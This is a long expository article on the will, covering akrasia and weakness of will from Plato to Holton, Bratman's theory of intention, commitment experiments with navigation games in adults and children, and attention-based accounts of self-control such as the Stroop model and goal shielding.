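# The will: how people, and machines, hold to one goal against competing pulls

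## What the will is, and why wanting something is not enough

The will is the capacity to settle on a goal and keep acting on it despite competing desires. People need it for anything that takes weeks or years, because something else will often look better along the way. Philosophers since Plato have written about the will, mostly by asking how it fails, and psychologists study it under names such as self-control, self-regulation and willpower. The same question has recently come up about AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own and may not keep to the goal they started with.

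Free will is a separate subject. That debate is about whether a person could have chosen otherwise, given everything that had happened up to then. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James took the question to be whether earlier causes fix the amount of effort a person makes. He thought psychology could not answer it and did not need to in order to do its work. Even if determinism is true, we still have to explain why some people finish their dissertations and others give up.

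### A student, an exam and a game

Consider a student whose exam is six weeks away. On Sunday afternoon she decides to study every evening until then. She also has a favourite video game, and at about seven each evening she would rather play it. (The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Will* (2025), uses a shorter version of the case, with one test and one tempting game.)

A student wants to pass an exam and also wants to play a game. A desire is just a pull towards something, and a person can have many at once, including ones that clash. Suppose she had only her desires to guide her. On Monday at seven the game is right there, and one evening out of forty-two will hardly decide the exam, so she plays. The same is true on Tuesday. She never stops wanting to pass, and she may want it more than she wants any single evening of play. But playing *tonight* is compatible with passing, so her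 desire to pass gives her no reason to stop tonight. After acting on her strongest desire for forty-two evenings, she has not opened the book.

Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), gives this argument with a smoker who wants to quit soon and also wants each next cigarette. The smoker's preference changes when a cigarette is close, even though he hasn't miscalculated. Someone who thinks that desires and beliefs explain all action can amend their account, for instance by adding a strong desire to be a person who sticks to decisions. Holton objects that keeping to a decision feels like a struggle, while the amended account describes only one desire outweighing another. His objection relies on how things feel, which is not the strongest kind of evidence. But even on the amended account, wanting to quit, or to pass, is not enough by itself.

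On Sunday the student formed an intention, which is a state of being settled on doing something. She could want to study without having settled whether she would, but intending to study closes the question, at least for now. Carruthers describes intentions as "cold" states, meaning that they carry no feeling of their own. He adds, crediting the philosopher Michael Bratman, that they still tend to last and to keep people from considering alternatives. Commitment is the hold that an intention has on later thought and action. Reconsideration is reopening the question of whether to do what one intends.

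Her intention is also of a special kind, because she formed it on Sunday knowing what seven o'clock on Monday would be like. Holton calls this a resolution, an intention formed to withstand desires one expects to have later. Someone who meant to eat at one restaurant and goes to another on a whim is fickle, but someone who resolved to study and then plays may be called weak-willed, which is a more serious charge. Her desire to play is a temptation, meaning a desire, usually for something near at hand, that conflicts with a goal already chosen. The game was not a temptation in the summer holidays, because she had not chosen any goal it could interfere with.

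Her will has to do two things over the six weeks. It has to hold the goal, so that she is still studying on a dull Wednesday in week four, and it has to keep competing desires from displacing that goal. She can fail at either one without failing at the other. She might forget about the exam and lose three evenings to laundry and email without feeling tempted by anything, or she might have the exam clearly in mind and start the game anyway.

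### Akrasia and weakness of will

Starting the game while thinking that she ought to be studying is the oldest puzzle in the subject. Plato's Socrates denied that this happens. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he claims that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue with the worse one. Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this plainly contradicts the observed facts. The Greek word akrasia, which translators of Aristotle render as "incontinence", is still used to mean acting against one's own judgement of what is best at that moment.

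Aristotle then had to explain how akrasia is possible. His answer, in the seventh book, is that a person can know something in one sense without using that knowledge, as someone asleep or drunk does, and that strong appetite puts people in much the same state. Suppose a man holds one general judgement that forbids tasting something and another that sweet things are pleasant. When he sees that the thing in front of him is sweet and he has an appetite for it, he reaches for it. He may still recite the judgement that forbids it, but only as an actor recites lines. A student who says "I ought to be revising" while loading a game is in the same position.

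Aristotle's account preserves much of Socrates' position, because what passion overcomes is less than full knowledge. Aristotle also accepts the consequence that animals cannot be akratic, since they have no general judgements to act against.

Some philosophers have moved further back towards Socrates' view. R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that judging that one ought to do something includes telling oneself to do it, so anyone who fails to act either could not help it or did not really make the judgement. J. L. Austin had a good counterexample, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At a college dinner, he takes two servings of an ice cream that the kitchen has divided into one per person. He may be going against his principles, but he does not lose control of himself or wolf it down. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

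Donald Davidson defined the calm cases in a 1970 paper. An agent acts akratically if she does one thing intentionally, believes that another is open to her, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. Two plausible principles seem to rule this out: if people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more, and when they act freely and intentionally, they do what they want more. Together, they seem to imply that a student who judges studying better will study. Davidson replied that "better, all things considered" is a judgement relative to a body of reasons. The student can make this judgement without concluding outright that studying is better, and the two principles apply only to the outright conclusion.

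This whole tradition treated akrasia and weakness of will as the same thing. Holton separates them, defining weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, whether or not one still judges it best. The student can show either failing without the other. Both ideas are already in Aristotle, who lists the common opinions that the incontinent man does what he knows is bad and that he is "ready to abandon" the result of his calculations.

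Suppose she never resolved anything. Each evening she thinks studying would be better, but she plays instead and has no plan ever to do otherwise. She is akratic every night for six weeks, but she is not weak-willed, because she has no resolution to break. Holton's own example is a man who finds the arguments against eating meat convincing but has never intended to give it up.

Now suppose she has made the Sunday resolution. At seven on Monday a friend invites her to a match. Within two minutes she has persuaded herself that a rested mind learns better and that playing tonight is best, so she plays. This is weakness of will, because she has dropped her resolution due to the very desire she formed it to withstand. It is not akrasia, because her action agrees with her judgement at that moment.

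The words "too readily" build a standard of reasonableness into Holton's definition. If the student catches flu in week three and stops for a few days, nobody will call her weak-willed. Because of this standard, two people who agree on everything she did can still disagree about whether her will was weak.

When two students break a resolution to study, one may admit that she ought to be studying while the other persuades herself that she needn't. Alison McIntyre, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thinks the first student, who is akratic, is usually the more rational. Philosophers have usually treated akrasia as the model case of irrationality, but McIntyre argues that judging the akratic student to be worse would reward people for rationalising. Her view seems right, if only because the akratic student will still know afterwards what she ought to do.

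Holton had also claimed that his definition captured the ordinary meaning of "weakness of will" and that akrasia was a philosophers' invention. He later took this back. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, surveyed people's judgements about cases and concluded that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster of features. Breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgement both count towards it, neither is enough alone, and the moral character of the act matters too. The distinction between breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgement still holds, since it never depended on the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It also allows for someone who is strong-willed in acting against her best judgement, a case Vida Yao discusses in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. An example would be a student who had resolved to finish a gaming tournament and grimly plays on while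 thinking that she ought to stop.

### Resolve and suppression

When the student succeeds, people say she has willpower. In *Willpower with and without effort*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2020) complains that writers on willpower assume everyone knows what it is, while their assumptions differ so much that "we talk past each other". They agree that it resists temptations, that it works while the temptation is present, and that the effort it takes limits how much people use it, but they disagree about how it works.

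One candidate is resolve, which in Ainslie's sense means keeping a plan attractive by seeing the present choice as one of a series rather than on its own. At seven on Monday, the student reckons that if she plays tonight she will probably play tomorrow too, so her exam prospects depend on what she does now. Resolve is thus one way of keeping her resolution, the intention she formed on Sunday. The other candidate is suppression, which means shutting out an urge or a rival option without weighing its value. The student keeps her eyes on the page, and when the thought of the game comes up, she doesn't follow it.

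Ainslie compares these to two ways of saving an unpopular bill in a legislature. Its sponsors can attach it to a bigger bill that members like, or hold the floor and avoid calling on the opposition.

Philosophers have mostly used "willpower" to mean resolve, and experimental psychologists have mostly used it to mean suppression. The psychologists had a practical reason, since an experimenter can produce suppression in an afternoon by asking volunteers to hold back a response repeatedly, whereas a resolution that lasts six weeks does not fit into a laboratory session. People get confused when they treat findings about one as findings about the other. If volunteers tire after twenty minutes of holding back a response, that is some evidence about whether a student can keep her eyes on the page for an evening, but much weaker evidence about whether she will still be studying in week five.

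The division between the disciplines is also rough. Holton is a philosopher, but his account of willpower centres on refusing to reconsider, which Ainslie counts as a sophisticated form of suppression. Ainslie thinks that suppression always takes effort and that resolve need not. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept his distinction but argue that the supposedly effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve that did take effort.

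### From James to the 1980s

James had put effort at the centre of willing long before this dispute. He thought the will acts directly only on ideas. If the thought of an action fills the mind completely, the person has already consented to it, and the movement follows. But people shy away from some thoughts "like frightened horses", and the effort of will is the effort to attend to such a thought. "To attend to it is the volitional act", he wrote. He summarised the doctrine in an index entry in his shorter textbook, *Psychology*, as "volitional effort is effort of attention".

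For the student, the unwelcome thought is the chapter on her desk, and if she keeps her mind on it long enough, she will find herself reading. James saw that this was slightly too simple, because people also decide while the rival thought is still fully in mind. They must then also consent to what they have chosen, an act he admitted he could not analyse further.

Psychologists did little with any of this for decades. The Victorians had prized willpower as a means of self-improvement, but interest in it faded early in the twentieth century, perhaps partly because the idea was so imprecise. Behaviourists, who came to dominate American psychology, explained human and animal behaviour through stimuli and rewards, without appealing to an inner capacity that nobody could observe. The standard economic model also had no role for the will, because it assumed that people choose whatever they most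 prefer. Under that assumption, a student who plays for forty-two evenings has simply shown that she preferred the game.

Researchers in more than one field returned to the subject in the 1980s. Experiments on delayed rewards had shown that preferences can reverse as the nearer reward approaches, which the economists' model did not allow for. In Germany, the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Julius Kuhl revived the study of volition and distinguished how people choose goals from how they carry them out. In 1987, Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treated intention as a distinct state of mind, not reducible to a mixture of desire and belief.

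## Settling on one goal so that long plans can be built on it

Bratman's case for treating intention as its own state of mind starts from two facts about people. They have little time to think, and they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

Suppose the student decided afresh at seven every evening what was best to do. She would have to estimate how much one evening adds to her chance of passing, how much passing matters and how much she would enjoy the game, all while tired and within reach of the game. She would save effort by thinking the question through once, on Sunday, and then acting on the answer. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) summarises Bratman's view that intentions let people with limited minds reuse earlier thinking instead of starting from scratch at every moment.

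Deciding in advance also makes a person predictable. Cheng and colleagues compare two dinner companions. One promises to come, and the other will come if, on the night, her wish for dinner outweighs her dislike of the traffic. Most people would rather book a table with the first. The student needs the same reliability from herself. If she agrees on Sunday to go through chapter five with a classmate in week three, she is relying on herself to have read it by then. Even someone who could think infinitely fast would need to decide in advance, because if two cafés are equally good places to meet, she can't work out which one her classmate is walking to just by thinking about the cafés.

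An intention meets these needs by changing how a person thinks afterwards. Besides leaving the question closed, which Bratman calls inertia, the student rules out options that are incompatible with what she intends. She can want to pass and want to spend exam week at a festival, but she can't sensibly intend both. And she now has to find the means, because someone who has decided to study in the evenings still has to decide where. (Computer scientists later designed software agents around the same division into beliefs, desires and intentions.)

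People can still revise an intention, and Bratman expected them to do so when they learn something important. When they ought to revise it is a separate question. He claimed that people change course less readily than they would if they always acted on whatever they currently wanted.

### Filling in a partial plan

On Sunday the student settles only that she will sit the exam, study every evening until then, and spend the last two weeks on past papers. She does not yet know which chapter she will read on the second Thursday. Bratman calls this a partial plan, and he thinks most human plans are like it.

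She fills in the gaps as she reaches them. On Monday she has to decide where to study, and she picks the library because her kitchen is noisy. In week two a friend offers her a ticket for an evening concert. She would love to go, but she has already set that evening aside for studying, so she doesn't weigh the concert against the exam. In week three she remembers that she needs past papers for week five and that the department office closes for a holiday in week four, so she collects them now. By the end of week four she is two chapters behind, so she drops the chapter least likely to come up and starts the past papers on time. By then she has changed her plan several times, but only in how she would reach her goal, and she made each change to keep that goal.

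Oddly, people can often predict the distant parts of a partial plan better than the near ones. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who has no plans for next week but has already decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics and visit the Louvre afterwards. On Sunday, the student can likewise say that she will be doing past papers in week five, though not what she will be reading in ten days' time.

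Settling on a goal lets people build later plans on earlier ones. If a student can count on sitting an exam, she can apply for a course that requires it, and if she can count on the course, she can agree to share a flat in the city where it is taught. She can do both without knowing how she will spend the months in between.

### How persistence limits the length of a plan

Planning like this works only if the early commitments last until the later ones depend on them. Suppose a person has the same chance, p, of abandoning a plan each day, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance that the plan survives n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows.

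If p is 1%, 74% of 30-day plans survive, as do about 66% of six-week plans like the student's, but only 2.6% of one-year plans do. If p is 0.1%, 69% of one-year plans survive, but only 16% of five-year plans, such as a medical degree, do. For 69% of five-year plans to survive, the daily risk would have to fall to 0.02%. Roughly, someone who cuts her daily risk of giving up to a tenth can take on plans ten times as long with the same odds of finishing.

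The arithmetic also shows why it can help to avoid reconsidering a plan, even for a person who nearly always keeps to it when she does reconsider. If she reconsiders every evening and gives up one time in a hundred, her daily risk of giving up is 1%. If she reconsiders on only one evening in ten, and is just as likely to give up each time, her average daily risk falls to 0.1%.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of how often people give up. Assuming a constant, independent risk is a simplification, partly because people differ in how likely they are to give up. If half of a group gives up at 0.1% a day and the other half at 1.9%, the average risk on the first day is 1%, but about 35% of the group will last a year, because most of those still going after a few months come from the lower-risk half. Bad days also come in runs, since someone who skipped Monday may find it easier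 to skip Tuesday. The risk may fall as a plan advances. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, found that people choosing between long-term goals favour those on which they have already made progress, even when another goal is more likely to succeed. The formula also treats giving up as permanent, whereas the student might lose a week and then go back to her books. It counts giving up as a failure, although some plans should be abandoned.

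### Steering towards two equally good restaurants

Bratman argued mostly from examples, while Cheng and colleagues looked for commitment in behaviour, using a computer game. They based the game on Buridan's ass, a philosophers' story about a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Players used the arrow keys to steer a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to one of two restaurants. The experimenters told them to reach either restaurant as quickly and in as few steps as possible, and offered a bonus for efficient play. They never mentioned intentions or commitment.

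The experimenters also ran a program on the same maps. It was a Markov decision process, a standard model that works out which move from each square brings the most reward in the long run, with random error added to make it about as imperfect as people. The program assigns value to both restaurants throughout, and nothing in it corresponds to having chosen one. If desires alone explained what people do, people should play much like the program.

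In the simplest version, fifty students at Zhejiang University in China played ten rounds each. They knew the character had a 10% chance of drifting to a neighbouring square at every step. In the tenth round, the experimenters rigged the drift. The first time a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game pushed the character the opposite way, leaving it closer to the second restaurant than to the first. Thirty-five of the fifty players (70%) went to their original restaurant anyway. The program never did so in its fifty runs. No player noticed anything unusual about the round.

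Persisting added only about two steps to a player's route, so this is a small irrationality. Some of the genuinely random drifts in earlier rounds make a cleaner comparison, because they left the two restaurants equally far away and persisting added no steps. Players kept to their original restaurant in 30 of 41 such cases, while the program chose each restaurant equally often. Players who had taken more steps before showing where they were going were also more likely to persist, which fits the idea that forming an intention takes time.

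Cheng and colleagues then added walls to the maps to create crossroads where a player could take either of two equally short routes. One route led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach. Someone who only wants to arrive has no reason to prefer either route, and the program showed no preference. But twenty students, who played 289 rounds each, took the single-restaurant route about 86% of the time when they came to the crossroads after four steps, and about 80% of the time after six. They had no reliable preference when they came to the crossroads at the start or after one step.

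The group repeated this with 61 people online. After four steps, players again preferred the single-restaurant route, but less strongly, taking it 64% of the time. This time, when the crossroads came immediately, players took that route only 34% of the time, so they preferred to keep both restaurants available. For about half of the online players, the experimenters shifted the restaurants by a square in each direction so that both routes led to both restaurants. The preference disappeared, so players can't just have liked the shape of the walls. They seem to have kept their options open until they had decided, and then closed one off.

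The last game tested for partial plans. Players ate dots, and there were always two on the screen. When a player ate one, the other stayed in place and a new one appeared. Someone who thinks only about the current dot should have no preference between the leftover dot and the new one when they are equally far away. The twenty students chose the leftover dot roughly 60% of the time, and they set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards the new one. They chose the leftover dot in 17% of rounds when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% when it was five steps further away. Distance mattered much more than which dot was older, but players apparently tended to pick their next target before reaching the current one.

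### Children of five and six

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave a shorter version of the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds from two kindergartens in Hangzhou. Across all distances, the six-year-olds chose the leftover dot 56.6% of the time, about as often as adults had (56.5%). The five-year-olds chose it 44.2% of the time, leaning towards whatever was new, although that result only just reached statistical significance.

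Zhai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that five-year-olds already distinguish intending to do something (planning to do it) from desiring to do it (wanting to). So children seem to understand what an intention is before they reliably commit to a future step themselves. Zhai and colleagues suspect that children who don't yet commit lack proactive control, which means keeping a goal active in advance rather than reacting once a distraction has appeared. They gave 49 of the same children a separate attention task, and those who relied more on proactive control also chose the leftover dot more often (a correlation of 0.40). *Age-related changes in the temporal dynamics of executive control* (2014) found that children shift from reactive to proactive control at five and get better at proactive control by six.

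A correlation in a small group of five- and six-year-olds is weak support for this explanation, because both abilities might improve with age. Younger children can also be persistent in other settings. Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. The children tended to stick with their choice even after it became the harder of the two. So around age six, children may be developing the ability to commit to a later step in a plan, rather than persistence in general.

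### Could saving effort explain the results?

A sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still deny that people need a separate state of intention. A player who has worked out a route to one restaurant would have to work out another in order to switch, and she may find it easier to take two extra steps. On this view, the program differs from people only because thinking takes it no effort.

Cheng and colleagues agree that the effort that thinking takes could explain why players persist after a setback, and they expect a finished theory of intention to be consistent with this explanation. Bratman has no reason to object, since one of his reasons why people need intentions is that they save thought. The disagreement is over whether this effort can explain the persistence by itself.

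There are some reasons to doubt that it can. On an empty grid, the player has almost nothing to work out. Zhai and colleagues also point out that in the dot game the new dot appears before the player has moved towards the leftover dot, so she has no movement to undo. This second argument is weakened by the fact that she may already have planned the route in her head, and has certainly had longer to look at the leftover dot.

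Choices at the crossroads are harder for the sceptic to explain by limited thinking. Picking at random between two equally short routes takes the least thought, and noticing which one keeps both restaurants available takes more. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, add that players who reach the crossroads later have had more time to work out the best policy. If limited thinking caused the bias, those players should show less of it, but they showed more.

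The sceptic might reply that the single-restaurant route saves effort because the player no longer has to keep comparing two destinations. But then players should like that route best at the very start, when they have the most comparing ahead of them, and they avoided it then. I think the sceptic's best answer is that deciding may take the most effort, so players put it off for as long as they can. But that answer relies on a difference between players who have decided and players who haven't, which the sceptic's argument was supposed to do without.

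Aenugu and O'Doherty's momentum model is a different way to avoid a separate state. In it, progress towards a goal adds to the goal's value, and the added value carries over from one choice to the next. They found that this explained people's choices better than the alternatives they tried. If they are right, the student's desire to pass simply grows as she works. Momentum could explain why players persisted after a setback. It explains less well what happened at the crossroads, where every step so far had brought both restaurants nearer, and in the dot game, where players often favoured a dot they had not yet tried to reach.

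### Acting for an imagined observer

Cheng and colleagues propose their own explanation for the crossroads, which is that people act, even when alone, as though someone were watching and trying to guess where they are going. In their account, our ancestors had to make their intentions readable to cooperate, and people now apply the same habit to themselves.

The 2022 paper turns this into a program. To begin with, the program values both restaurants equally and moves accordingly. After each move, an imagined observer inside the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each restaurant is to be the goal, given the moves so far. While the two probabilities are nearly equal, the program carries on as before. Once they differ by more than a set threshold, it picks a restaurant at random, weighted by those probabilities, and stops counting the reward from the other one. It then maximises

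reward = r(chosen restaurant) + α × r(legibility)

A square has high legibility if someone would enter it on the way to the chosen restaurant but not on the way to the other. The number α sets how much legibility counts.

Cheng and colleagues fitted the threshold and α to human choices at the crossroads, and the program's choices then had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they fitted two numbers to only five data points. The program's behavior after a setback is better evidence. With the same two numbers, it returned to its original restaurant 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people on the same maps.

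They then asked sixty people to watch replays and guess where the character was going. About halfway through, viewers gave the true destination an average probability of 0.73 when a person had been playing and 0.66 when the purely reward-maximising program had. People's routes are easier to read, but this does not show that players chose them in order to be readable, because closing off one restaurant makes anyone easier to predict, whatever their reason.

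A better test is to vary whether players think they are alone. In 2025, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the rigged-drift game in four settings, with fifty new players in each. When players were alone in a private room, 56% kept to their original restaurant. When an assistant sat behind them reading a book, 86% did. The figure was 92% for players who shared the screen with another person, and 88% for those who shared it with a program they took to be a person. The experimenters had told the players who shared a screen that the other player's moves would not affect theirs.

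So company makes people more committed, even when sticking to their goal takes extra steps and the other person is ignoring them. It also affects which goal they choose. Players went to a different restaurant from the program in 70% of rounds, apparently because they felt it had claimed the one it was heading for. *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind in children's and adults' decision-making* (Cheng, Main and colleagues, 2025) reports early signs of the same behaviour in children aged five to seven.

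These results should be treated with some caution. The four settings were separate experiments, and the baseline is not very stable, since the figure for solitary players was 70% in the original study and 56% in this one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported at a conference that a mere onlooker makes people commit sooner, but the full paper found no difference in timing. More than half of the players also persisted when they were alone. To explain this, the theory has to assume that they were imagining an observer, which nobody has tested directly.

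### Do intentions reduce to desires and beliefs?

Philosophers who want to avoid treating intention as a separate mental state have usually tried to define it in terms of desires and beliefs. In the 1970s, Robert Audi proposed that to intend to do something is, roughly, to expect to do it and to want to do it more than anything that conflicts with it. This definition has trouble with a choice between two equally good restaurants. Someone who has picked one may have learned nothing new about it and need not want to go there more than she did before, yet she has settled on going there.

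Roderick Chisholm gave an older argument against reduction. A man who intends to poison his uncle sets off to buy the poison. On the way, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man has got what he wanted without doing what he intended. I don't find this very persuasive, because a defender of the desire theory can reply that he wanted to kill his uncle *by poisoning him*, and that desire remains unfulfilled.

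The navigation experiments are further evidence against the desire theory, but they refute only a simple version of it. The program in them gets rewards only from the two restaurants. If its designers also rewarded it for being consistent, or for being easy to read, it would behave more like a person. Holton's opponent defended the theory in the same way in the case of the smoker.

The imagined-observer program makes that addition, and once it has picked a restaurant it is just another reward-maximiser. But its behaviour also depends on the step where it picks one restaurant and stops counting the other's reward, and that step is neither an extra reward nor a belief about the map. If we say the program has merely acquired a new set of desires, we are using "desire" to include a state that settles a question, excludes the alternatives and lasts, which Bratman called an "intention".

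Carruthers argues that cognitive scientists already rely on a notion of intention that they cannot reduce to anything else, although they often study it as prospective memory. This is the ability to remember to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. He also argues that intentions, unlike desires, have no strength of their own. The student can want to pass a little or a lot, but she has either decided to study tonight or she hasn't. The number of her other plans that depend on that decision can vary, and so can how well her values support it.

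Desires and feelings play a large part in his explanation of why intentions last. If the student values being steadfast, recalling her intention gives her a desire to carry it out. Signs of progress feel good, and noticing that an alternative would get in the way feels bad, which discourages her from considering it further. A defender of the desire theory could welcome all of this, but these feelings favour the textbook over the game only because she has already decided to study, a question her desires alone had left open.

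## How attention keeps one goal active and suppresses its rivals

The student decides on Sunday to study, but she has to act on that decision at seven on Monday, after a day of hardly thinking about the exam. Something has to remind her of the decision, which then has to compete with a game already on the screen.

Carruthers describes how this could happen. A group of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, becomes active, and the student remembers that she meant to study. The active goal directs her attention to things relevant to studying, such as the textbook on the shelf. It also directs her memory, so she asks herself where she left her notes, and it prepares the movements to fetch them.

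At each step, strengthening one thing weakens its competitors. When she attends to the page, her brain responds less to the other things in view. When she prepares to reach for the book, she becomes less prepared to reach for the controller. Her intention partly sustains itself because the game now gets less of the attention that would make it tempting. James said that the effort of will is an effort of attention, and Carruthers's account suggests why attention might be enough, at least sometimes, to keep her to her goal.

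### Naming the colour of a word

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, explain this kind of competition with the Stroop task, a standard psychological test. A person sees the word GREEN printed in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The right answer is "red", but adults are so practised at reading that "green" comes to mind first.

Cohen and two colleagues built a computer model of the task in 1990. It has two pathways to a spoken response, one from the written word and one from the ink colour. The word pathway has stronger connections because it has had more practice, so the model by default responds "green" to the word "green" in red ink. Another unit represents the goal of naming the colour. When this unit is active, it sends extra activity into the colour pathway, and the model responds "red".

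Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the word pathway has a strength of 5 and the colour pathway 2. If the goal adds 4 to the colour pathway, that pathway is stronger, by 6 to 5. If the goal fades to half its strength, it adds only 2, and the word pathway is stronger, by 5 to 4. The person then reads out the word "green", even though she still intends to name the colour.

The goal unit is the same whether the ink is red or blue, so it does not carry the answer. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the route while the trains run on tracks elsewhere. Consistent with this, some patients with frontal damage can still do each part of a task but can't organise the parts. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream.

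The two responses in the model compete, so strengthening one weakens the other, and nothing has to suppress the word directly. Miller and Cohen conclude that attention and inhibition are two effects of one mechanism. Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, also argue that psychologists should treat inhibition as a result people try to achieve, rather than as the process that achieves it. If this is right, the student may do better by getting interested in chapter three than by telling herself not to think about the game.

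The goal has to stay active for as long as the competition lasts. Miller and Cohen give the example of a visitor to England who crosses several streets safely while remembering that traffic comes from the right, then forgets where she is and looks left. Reminders help keep the goal active. Hutchison (2022) describes Kane and Engle's argument that in the Stroop task, each mismatch between a word and its ink color reminds people of the goal. When most of the words match their ink, people can read them and still be right, so they have to remember the goal without help. Differences in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, then matter more. The student's evenings are more like the second case, because nothing goes visibly wrong when she opens her email.

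### Where the rival pulls come from

In the Stroop task the rival is a habit, but temptations have other sources too. Researchers who study decisions often distinguish three systems that control behaviour. Pavlovian responses are reflex-like reactions to particular signals, as when the student's phone buzzes and she looks at it. Habits are actions that past rewards have made automatic. At seven she may reach for the controller because she did so every evening last summer. Goal-directed control chooses actions by predicting where they will lead. It can also favour the game, if she works out that her friends are online and that a match would be fun.

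Experimenters use a devaluation test to tell habits from goal-directed actions. They train an animal to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants any, and see whether it still presses. An animal that is predicting the outcome stops, while one acting from habit carries on until it learns from experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Long training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits. The neuroscientist Eleanor Holton (2024) gives a human example in her thesis, *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*. While writing it, she caught herself reaching for another biscuit ten minutes after setting herself the goal of not eating any.

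In her dissertation, the philosopher Julia Haas (2014) argues that clashes between these systems explain akrasia, or weakness of will. On her account, different clashes produce different kinds of akrasia that feel the same to the person, which would explain why introspection has settled so little. Haas also doubts that "the will" exists. Her evidence counts against a single mechanism that resists all temptations in the same way. But a person can have the ability to keep to a goal even if it depends on several systems working together, as the ability to ride a bicycle does.

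Toddlers have little self-control, and it increases into young adulthood while the prefrontal cortex and its connections to the brain's emotional systems are still developing. Carruthers cites research in which the maturation of the prefrontal cortex predicted adolescents' self-control. He takes this to mean that the signals that weaken rival thoughts and actions grow stronger, so a twenty-year-old can keep to a long-term goal more easily than she could at fourteen. He also attributes the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to a delay in the same development. That is a stronger claim, because finding delayed development in people with ADHD does not by itself show that the delay causes their symptoms.

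The balance can also change overnight. After a night without sleep, people react more emotionally and have less control over those reactions. (Whether an evening of resisting temptation has a similar effect is a separate dispute, about effort and fatigue.)

### Does thinking of one goal hide the others?

If goals compete as colours and words do, bringing one to mind should make the others harder to think of. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), in *Forgetting all else*, reported this effect in six studies and called it goal shielding. When they activated a goal that people were committed to, alternative goals came to mind less readily. The effect depended on how committed people were to the first goal, how tenacious they tended to be about goals in general, how anxious or depressed they were, and how strongly they preferred to have questions settled (their need for closure).

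The effect was stronger when the alternative served the same larger purpose. If the student has started working through the textbook, she should find it especially hard to think of watching the recorded lectures, which would also help her pass. The effect was weaker when the alternative helped with the first goal, so she should still be able to think of collecting past papers. This pattern is useful for getting things done, since a second route to the same end is mostly a distraction once the first is under way. Shah and colleagues found that shielding helped people pursue and attain their goals.

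Shielding a goal from its rivals does not necessarily help if the goal is a bad one. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations* (2025) raises the concern that shielding may keep people in crisis from thinking of seeking help, particularly since anxiety and acute stress seem to strengthen shielding.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the six studies, and attempts to replicate related findings have had mixed results. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of a well-known claim that reading words such as "strive" improves performance by activating a goal of doing well. There was no effect in 98 people, and none in another 66 after a delay that was supposed to strengthen it. Those experiments tried to give people a goal by having them read certain words, whereas Shah and colleagues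 were interested in goals that people already had, so the failures are only a reason for caution.

Parts of the idea have better support. In *Attentional Priority for Temporary Goals*, Wentura replicated earlier findings that people give priority to things connected with a goal they have just received, even when those things look nothing like what they are searching for. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) showed people irrelevant words while they worked on a computer task. In three experiments, people still deliberating about a decision later recognised more of the words than people in the frame of mind for carrying out a decision already made.

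These results suggest that a settled goal makes people notice what is relevant to it and take in less of everything else. They don't show that the brain actively inhibits other goals. Researchers have asked the same question about memory, where recalling some items from a set makes related ones harder to recall. Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018), in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, reanalysed the evidence that inhibition causes this forgetting and failed to replicate it. It may not matter much to the student whether her brain inhibits the thought of the game or just favours the thought of the book, since she ends up reading either way.

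### Filling a net with crab

Goal shielding concerns what comes to mind. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a narrower focus also makes people stay with a goal too long.

Thirty people played a game in which they filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn they saw how much of each creature was on offer and chose one. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched from crab to octopus lost all the crab. Each full net earned 25 pence, and a partly filled net earned nothing. The number of turns was fixed, so players did best by filling nets quickly. The offers drifted from turn to turn, and sometimes one suddenly rose or collapsed.

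Suppose a player has 15 crab in a net that holds 40. If the crab offer falls to 2 a turn while octopus rises to 10, and both stay there, she should switch, because filling the net would take 13 more turns with crab but only 4 if she starts again with octopus. If she has 25 crab and the crab offer is still 5 a turn, she should stay with crab, because she needs only 3 more turns.

The experimenters compared the players with a program that simulated many possible futures and chose the creature likely to fill the net soonest. The program predicted the players' choices better than simpler rules did, which means the players were thinking ahead. But they stayed with their current creature longer than the program would have, and became more reluctant to switch as the net filled.

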